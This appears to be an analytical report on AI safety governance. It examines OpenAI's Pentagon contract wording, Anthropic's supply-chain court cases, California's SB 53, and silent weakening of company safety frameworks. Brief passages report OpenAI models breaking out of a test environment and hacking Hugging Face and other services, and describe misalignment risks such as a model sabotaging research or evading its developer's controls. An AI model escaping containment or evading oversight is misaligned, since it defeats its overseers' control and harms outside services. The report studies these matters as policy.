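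OpenAI began negotiating on Wednesday, 25 February, and signed on Friday evening, after Anthropic's deadline had passed. Its contract allows use "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives two reasons for signing: the military needed strong AI models, and a deal might calm the dispute between the government and the AI companies. OpenAI also believed it could enforce limits through technical safeguards, which made the permissive phrase less of a concern. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted the company had moved too fast, according to TheZvi.

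### Three statements of OpenAI's limit on weapons

OpenAI has stated its limit on autonomous weapons in three ways, which forbid different things.

- The company's published red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems."
- Altman's summary of the agreement speaks of "human responsibility for the use of force".
- The contract bars the AI system from directing autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

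The red line has no exceptions. An OpenAI model that directs an autonomous weapon crosses it, whether or not an officer is watching. The only real uncertainty is the scope of "direct", which surely includes choosing targets but might not include planning a drone's route to its patrol area.

Altman's phrase places no limit on what the model may do, since a commander can be held responsible for the result even if the model chose every target.

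The contract bars a use only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The model directs the weapon *independently*. If an officer has to approve each strike, the model is arguably not acting independently, even if the approval is a formality.
2. The weapon is *autonomous*. The published text does not define the word.
3. Some law, regulation or Department policy *requires human control* in that case.

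Suppose that the military uses an OpenAI model to pick targets for a group of armed drones.

| What happens | Red line | "Human responsibility" | Contract clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each strike | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Nobody approves the strikes, and a rule requires human control | Forbidden | Allowed if a commander answers for the result | Forbidden |
| Nobody approves the strikes, and no rule requires human control | Forbidden | Allowed if a commander answers for the result | Allowed |

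The last row may be a common case. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not use "human control" as its standard. A Department lawyer could therefore argue that the directive never triggers the clause. OpenAI could reply that the parties must have had the directive in mind, because the next sentence of the contract cites it. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI would not need it if the clause had repeated the red line.

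OpenAI's other red line on automation changed in the same way. The company rules out using its technology for "high-stakes automated decisions", with social credit systems as its example. The contract bars the model only from taking over high-stakes decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker", so the clause does not cover decisions that no existing rule requires a person to approve.

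### If the Department rewrites its policy

The words "Department policy" make the clause depend on a document that the customer writes. Suppose current policy requires an officer to approve every drone strike, so the contract bars the model from directing those drones on its own. A year later, the Department exempts strikes on unmanned equipment. The model may now direct drones on its own in those strikes, although nobody has edited the contract or asked OpenAI to agree. If the new policy is classified, OpenAI might not know about it unless its cleared staff see it.

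OpenAI rejects this reading. It says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that later changes would therefore not loosen the limits. If so, the exemption for unmanned equipment would not affect OpenAI's models.

The published wording gives OpenAI's claim little support. Its only date is in the sentence on testing systems before deployment, which cites Directive 3000.09 "(dtd 25 January 2023)". The sentence about human control has no date and uses the present tense, referring to what policy "requires". Since the drafters dated one reference, a court might well infer that they deliberately left the others open to change. According to TheZvi, almost all the legal opinions on OpenAI's claim were that it was mistaken, though he could see a case that the directive itself was frozen. An unpublished part of the contract may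 give OpenAI a better argument. Adding "as in force on 27 February 2026" after "Department policy" would have settled the question.

Even on the less favorable reading, some of the contract's limits are harder to change than others, depending on who can revise the text each one refers to.

| What the contract refers to | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches | The states and Congress by amendment, or the courts by reinterpreting it |
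| National Security Act, Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Posse Comitatus Act | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work | The president |
| Department policy and directives | The Department |

The Department, as the customer, controls the limit in the last row, and its commander-in-chief controls the one in the row above. A limit tied to an act of Congress is much firmer, since the Department cannot repeal it. But Congress has not legislated on every use that worries the AI companies, which is why Amodei objected to "any lawful use".

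### The surveillance clause and "intentionally"

OpenAI's red line on surveillance is "No use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance." The contract signed on 27 February barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities", meaning the laws, order and directives listed just before that phrase. On 2 March OpenAI announced two more sentences. One prohibits the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of U.S. persons or nationals. Under the other, "the Department understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through purchased personal data.

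| | Red line | Clause of 27 February | Amendment of 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | "mass domestic surveillance" | "unconstrained monitoring" | "domestic surveillance", tracking and monitoring |
| Scale | Mass surveillance only | Unclear | Any scale |
| Purchased data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Expressly covered |
| Purpose of the user | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Must be intentional or deliberate |
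| Link to existing law | None | "as consistent with these authorities" | "Consistent with applicable laws" |

Amodei's example shows how much the amendment added. Suppose a Department office buys a year of location records for every phone in a city, then asks the model who attended a protest outside a military base. Under the February clause, the office could argue that it bought the records lawfully, that openly sold records are not "private", and that a search limited to one city and one event is not "unconstrained". On an ordinary reading, the amendment forbids the search. It goes further than the red line, because it would also cover deliberate surveillance of a single American.

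The word "intentionally" weakens this limit. Suppose the office searches the same records for contacts of a suspected foreign agent, and the model produces profiles of 3,000 Americans who stayed at the same hotels. The office was not looking for them, so it could say it did not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance. Keeping the profiles and searching them again would be harder to excuse. During its own negotiations, Anthropic warned the Pentagon that using Claude in this area could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to the Northern District of California order. The word "intentionally" leaves out that case, and it also means that anyone alleging a violation has to show what the user had in mind.

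Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thought the amendment was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith. In comments that TheZvi reproduces, he then described how an "evil" Department lawyer might get around it. The lawyer would start with FISA, which the amendment cites and under which surveillance means intercepting communications. Analyzing purchased location data would then not count as surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time, so a single query about who visited a mosque would be neither. And "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" is weaker than "this limitation prohibits".

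The argument from FISA is the least convincing of these. The amendment expressly covers the use of "commercially acquired" information, and those words would have no effect if buying and analyzing data could never count as surveillance. The argument about single queries is better, because an analyst could learn a lot about someone from a series of searches that each looked like a one-off. The phrase "The Department understands" records only one party's reading, but the Department would find it awkward to tell a court later that it had understood something else.

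OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This would exclude the most likely users of the purchased data. But the two published sentences do not contain this exclusion, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a term of the contract or an assurance given alongside it.

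### OpenAI's case for technical safeguards

OpenAI's answer to these criticisms is that the wording is only one layer of protection. It maintains that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, for four reasons:

- **Cloud-only deployment.** The models run in data centers and not on "edge devices" such as drones. OpenAI says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device.
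- **Control of the safety systems.** OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other controls around a model. It runs and updates classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden requests, and doesn't supply models without safety training.
- **Cleared staff.** OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".
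- **The contract and the law.** OpenAI can terminate the agreement if the government breaks its terms, and existing law already restricts domestic surveillance.

The company says other AI labs, by contrast, have reduced their technical guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. A usage policy is a promise by the customer, and a supplier that cannot see what the customer does may never learn that the promise was broken.

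The evidence from Anthropic's lawsuit supports OpenAI on this point. The Northern District of California order treats it as undisputed that Anthropic's restrictions were "a purely contractual limit" with no technical enforcement, and that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. One safeguard scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the safeguard could not block anything. TheZvi says instead that classifiers could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers could monitor queries. The court order is the better source because it rests on evidence that the government had strong reason to contest. Anthropic still had some technical protection, because it could train Claude to decline certain tasks.

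OpenAI's technical layers, however, prevent less than the company suggests. Restricting a model to the cloud keeps it off the drone, but a model in a data center could still choose targets and send them to the drone by radio. That arrangement fails if the enemy jams the link, so the restriction does rule out some of the weapons that militaries most want, but it does not stop an OpenAI model from directing autonomous weapons. TheZvi reports that Anthropic thought the cloud restriction made no difference, because any such use of its models would have been in the cloud anyway.

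A classifier can recognize a request to follow a named American, but it would have more trouble with a table of phone identifiers and coordinates. It also cannot tell from a prompt whether Department policy requires human control of a particular weapon. Cleared staff could help with such cases if they see enough of the work and can stop it. OpenAI has not published any term that lets them stop an operation.

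It is also unclear whether OpenAI may refuse a lawful request. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI claims full discretion over a safety stack designed to refuse some requests. According to TheZvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the wording because they believed that, under an "all lawful use" clause, a company could not deliberately build its safeguards to refuse lawful requests. If that is right, the safety stack may block only what the contract's text forbids. If OpenAI's discretion takes priority, it can block far more.

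The public cannot settle this, because OpenAI has released only the paragraph on lawful purposes and weapons, the paragraph on intelligence work, and the two sentences of the amendment. It has described the terms on cloud deployment, the safety stack and staff without quoting them. The released excerpts contain no definitions and no rule for which term prevails if two conflict.

### The supply chain rulings and other companies' contracts

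On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department. Michael was still negotiating, and on 4 March, a day after the formal determination, he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

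The Department used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The outcomes differed largely because the statutes define a supply chain risk in different words. One, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it. On 27 August 2026, the federal court in Northern California held that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The court found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

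The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers instead to the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law, two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the majority thought the Department could reasonably fear that it would train Claude to refuse tasks the Department considered lawful and necessary. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute.

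Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it required deception. Under that reading, an honest, openly stated restriction would not be a supply chain risk. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or face the same label.

The majority's reading is a problem for OpenAI's strategy. OpenAI relies mainly on its power to change its safeguards while the Pentagon is using its models, and Michael had cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" as a danger. If OpenAI used this power to refuse lawful requests, it would be doing what the majority described. The Department has no reason to object now because it agreed to OpenAI's arrangement, but it could use the ruling as a strong threat in any later disagreement about what the safeguards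 should block.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed several earlier rulings for the executive. In the meantime, the designation remains in force and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In September, the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work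 off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

Outsiders know much less about the Pentagon's contracts with other AI companies. TheZvi reported in March that xAI had also signed an agreement for classified networks. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, and his January memo requires "any lawful use" in all their contracts. Contracts with that phrase can still set other limits, and OpenAI's sets several. OpenAI asked the Department to offer the same terms to every lab, but it has not said whether any of them accepted.

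## When the wording is tested by law and by events

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but since January 2026 California has been able to fine a large AI developer for violating its own framework. A company's choice between "will" and "may" in its framework can now determine whether it has broken the law.

### How voluntary text became enforceable

California's SB 53 applies in full to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

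The statute sets few safety standards of its own, so the framework gets its legal force from the words "comply with". The framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and cybersecurity. A company could describe its approach by writing "we decide case by case whether to use outside testers". If it wrote "outside testers will examine every model" instead, it would break the law by leaving one model unexamined.

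| Words in SB 53 | What they require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "comply with" | Following the company's own framework | How to settle a dispute about what the framework means |
| "as appropriate" | A yearly review, with updates where appropriate | Whether the company ever has to change anything |
| "material modification" | Publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days | Which edits are material, and how much the justification must cover |
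| "materially false or misleading" | Accuracy about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework | When an inaccurate statement was still "reasonable under the circumstances" |
| "per violation" | A penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity | Whether one release without a safeguard is one violation or many |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the statute does not define "material modification". Zhu's definition of a material change applies to individual commitments, whereas California's phrase applies to the whole framework. A company that made one safeguard optional could therefore argue that it had not materially modified a forty-page framework.

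A company could also weaken a requirement on the day it releases a model and publish the new text 30 days later. The statute does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The exemption does not cover breaches of the framework itself, so a company that sincerely misread its own rules could still owe a penalty, although a court might consider the violation less severe.

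Companies that sign the EU code of practice can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Each update needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. "How" could mean a list of every altered commitment or a single line about revised governance, and Zhu thinks the single line would be enough. But the AI Office receives every version, so it can compare the texts without relying on the changelog.

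New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

### Why vague text is safer for the company

Suppose two companies each spend 150 hours testing a new model before release. In its framework, the first company promised "at least 200 hours of testing", while the second promised "testing appropriate to the model's risk". The first company has broken California law and the second probably has not, although they did the same work. A lawyer for the first company would have good reason to suggest the second company's wording.

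Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The framework commits Anthropic to a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. By July 2026 it had been through four versions, but Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier ones from its website, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

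OpenAI also separated the two kinds of document. In May 2026, it introduced its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework continues to cover "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". A company that keeps its more demanding promises out of its legal document can drop them later at less risk.

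The second document has an innocent explanation. SB 53 and the EU code each prescribe a list of subjects, and regulators can more easily use a text organized around those lists. According to Zhu, when Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, it also moved its commitments on security audits into a legal compliance document, which may have made them easier to enforce.

xAI's revisions are more suggestive. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. The conflict was obvious because the limit was a number. xAI's decision to drop the number in June 2026, with SB 53 in force, is what the incentive predicts, though the company may have had other reasons.

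By contrast, the April 2026 revisions by Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they weakened. Among the eight revisions that Zhu could compare with a company's own account, the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them was 78% before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterward. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect.

The vague wording also predates the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve companies already used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Liability therefore cannot have caused the vague wording, but it gives companies a new reason not to make it more precise.

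The small penalty weakens the incentive. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. A company's lawyers probably worry more about an investigation and the publicity than about a fine that small. The fine also gives a company little reason to keep a promise that has become expensive.

SB 53 limits the advantage of vague text. Its ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about "its management of catastrophic risk", not only what it says about its official framework. If Anthropic falsely told the public that it was following its voluntary policy, it could break the law even if that policy was not its official framework. The statute also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general. These employees may know, for example, that "appropriate" testing took only an afternoon, which outsiders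 could not learn from the text.

The definition of a framework might also help the attorney general. It covers "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the voluntary policies quite accurately. The attorney general could argue that a company cannot escape liability by giving a second document a more legal-sounding title. The company would reply that the statute requires "a" framework and that it has supplied one. Both readings are plausible, and the choice between them decides whether the detailed promises are enforceable or only the thin ones.

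The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the statute is right not to be prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical rules, but points out that public companies do not write their own accounting standards either; an expert board does, under a federal regulator. A similar arrangement for AI would remove a company's incentive to be vague, because it would no longer write the text used to judge it. The EU code partly follows this approach by requiring a company's framework to meet specified criteria for managing risk.

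### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model and the first that the company treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

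The framework connects each capability to a risk and a set of safeguards. These are the parts of the row on High cybersecurity capability that matter here:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations |
| Associated risk | More cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that gets around OpenAI's own controls |
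| Safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", a rule that applies to "large-scale internal deployment" |

Safeguards against misalignment are meant to stop a model from pursuing harmful aims of its own, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI deployed the model without these safeguards and therefore violated both its own framework and SB 53.

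OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a system card note, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out something like a major cyberattack without human direction. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

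OpenAI's reading depends on matching each safeguard to a risk. The table mentions models evading OpenAI's controls only in combination with long-range autonomy, so on this reading a model without that autonomy does not pose the risk or need the safeguard. The column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", somewhat supports this.

The critics read the safeguards column literally, as requiring the safeguards for large-scale internal deployment without any condition about autonomy. In their view, the middle column explains why OpenAI worries about such models but does not change when the requirement applies.

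Two other passages in OpenAI's framework favor the critics. A separate table on long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report when a model has High capability in any tracked area, rather than when it is autonomous, though OpenAI could point out that the column is headed "Potential response". The framework also lists arguments OpenAI might use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". OpenAI could therefore have argued in a safeguards report that a model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, but under its February reading it did not have to make that case in a report.

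The difference matters because OpenAI had little evidence to put in such a report. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would be inadequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. US government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours on difficult cyber tasks. This finding makes the lack of a good test harder to dismiss, though it does not prove that the model could carry out an attack without human direction.

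OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not properly measure that capability.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it.

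The critics' reading fits the text better. A condition in one cell does not usually limit a safeguard required in the cell beside it, and the framework could have included the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy". OpenAI may still be right about what it meant. SB 53 refers to compliance with the framework, not with the intentions behind it, but a judge might consider those intentions when deciding what an unclear sentence means. The statute has no rule for resolving such ambiguity. If courts gave companies the benefit of the doubt, they would have even more reason to write ambiguous commitments.

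The note raises a second legal problem, because the statute also leaves open whether a published interpretation can be a "material modification." If the critics are right, OpenAI narrowed a safety requirement by explaining it in a different document. The framework's text stayed the same, so a reader who compared versions would have found no edit.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

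Google faced a similar dispute the same month. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gallagher suspect that users had been using the newer model all along. If an increase of more than fifty percentage points is not "material", the commitment requires very little. Google's first answer avoided the question of whether the increase was material by disputing whether there was a new model to test.

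### Did the framework require OpenAI's August pause?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI then paused some of its training. News reports linked the pause to the company's Preparedness Framework and to Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the hack. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) described a slowdown of Astra's development "as required by" the framework. Forlini reported that OpenAI had found Astra to be a Critical risk and that the framework had committed the company to pausing at that level.

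OpenAI's own posts give a more complicated sequence:

| Date | Assessment of Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| After the July hack | None published | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks |
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability | Paused Astra activities that did not yet meet new security controls |
| 18 August | "May" be Critical | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and continued some Astra training |
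| 28 August | No new assessment published | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Meets the Critical threshold | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident that covered only "certain training for Astra". The company designated Astra as Critical four days after restarting the large training run.

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" once a model reaches Critical cyber capability, until the company has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. Version 2 did not contain these standards, so the text required OpenAI to halt development if Astra reached the threshold.

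It is uncertain whether the model had reached the Critical threshold by 7 August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule this out. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical capability or that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach it, but the halt applies only to models that have reached it. On a strict reading, "cannot rule out" did not trigger the halt. Yet in February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, and the same caution in August would have required a halt.

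OpenAI stopped the Astra work that fell short of the new controls and let the rest continue, which was narrower than a halt. The framework does not define "development", but the term would ordinarily include training and testing a model.

The halt could also be very short, because it ends when OpenAI has *specified* the standards, even if it has not finished meeting them. The post of 7 August listed isolated testing environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for model weights and other controls. If that list was the new standard, OpenAI could have ended the halt on the day it began. A separate sentence in the framework would still have required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

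In another respect, the two-week pause was broader than the framework required. It covered models other than Astra and followed a security breach, which is not a trigger for the halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the breach, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in the company's research. None of the three posts cites the instruction to halt. Sam Altman explained on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities "were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That general principle leaves the company to decide when to act and for how long.

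The framework therefore required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards for Astra, but probably not to pause training on its other models. It may also have required OpenAI to stop developing Astra completely, which OpenAI did not do. Saying that the framework forced OpenAI to pause overstates the text's role.

The pause is still evidence that a leading developer will sometimes stop even when stopping is expensive, though a serious incident changed OpenAI's behavior more visibly than the risk of a fine had. Forlini calls it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety reasons. The company reported "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, several times the maximum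 penalty for one violation of SB 53.

OpenAI's two-week pause is weaker evidence that if one company pauses, others will follow. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate such pacing between companies and countries.

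OpenAI had also written in the framework that "we expect to further update" the document before any model reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. "Expect" is on the second rung, so missing the update was not a breach. But the delay left OpenAI to define adequate protection for a Critical model while it was preparing to release one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way.

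By August, OpenAI had published a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. If the law covers only that document, breaking the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt would not by itself be a violation.

### Pre-emption and Anthropic's leaked bill

Both companies have since tried to change the law. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked for the law to go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that the request might both help prevent a catastrophe and hinder OpenAI's competitors.

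Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but in October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights in place. After several days of criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

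SB 53 combines several duties in one sentence, so the exact wording of a federal act overriding it would matter. An act that overrode state *laws* requiring public disclosure might displace the whole statute, including the duty to comply with a framework. An act that overrode only state *requirements to disclose* might remove the duty to publish but keep the duty to comply. Companies would then have to follow frameworks that the public might have no right to read. California would not need to vote on either outcome, since SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

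The bill would let the federal government block a model, which California cannot do under SB 53, but only in narrow cases. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

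Those figures match California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers risks that are "foreseeable and material". Replacing "material" with "imminent" would make the definition much harder to meet. A model that could help a terrorist group build a weapon over the next two years poses a material risk now, but the government might struggle to show that the risk was imminent until the group had nearly finished.

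Critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim considered Anthropic's version weaker because it made models much harder to block and set no standards or licensing for outside evaluators. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they checked could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, so the word "imminent" would also limit what the government heard from them.

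## How much is weakened and how much of it is announced

Because individual edits cannot show how often companies weaken their commitments or how often they announce it, Zhu traced every commitment through twelve revisions of company safety frameworks.

### How Zhu counted the changes

Five of the twelve developers with frameworks (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) have issued only one labeled version. The other seven have made nineteen revisions between them. Zhu traced twelve of these and left out seven, including the five for which Anthropic published a redline.

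For each revision, Zhu listed the commitments in the older version, looked for their counterparts in the newer one, and then searched the newer one for commitments with no predecessor. This produced 710 entries, which Zhu labeled retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another. Every label except "retained" marks a material change.

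Zhu also sorted the changes by what the company disclosed in its own account. A change was "announced" if the company stated the change and its direction, "partly announced" if it mentioned only the commitment or group concerned, and "silent" if it mentioned neither. Zhu did not count posts by individual employees, so Karnofsky's long explanation of Anthropic's version 3.0 could not improve the company's result.

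These labels give two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes in version 2 of its framework. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which counts the partly announced ones, is 24 of 42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which leaves them out, is 10 of 42, or 24%. OpenAI introduced its change log as a list of "key changes" and did not claim that it was complete.

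### Results for eight revisions

The rates cover only the eight revisions for which the company published an account.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
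| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the combined rates are 59% to 69% (strict) and 26% to 35% (lenient). About a third of the changes, such as Microsoft's change to its review schedule, were partly announced.

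xAI published the other four revisions without any account of the changes, so Zhu does not calculate a rate for the company. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the combined strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Anthropic's version 3.0 had the most material changes of any revision. Of the 60 that affected existing commitments, 56 weakened, removed or relocated them. In its announcement, Anthropic explained at length why parts of the old policy had not worked and described three "key elements" of the new one, but it did not list the changes. It mentioned the new Risk Reports but not that it had dropped its rule calling for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power, or its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

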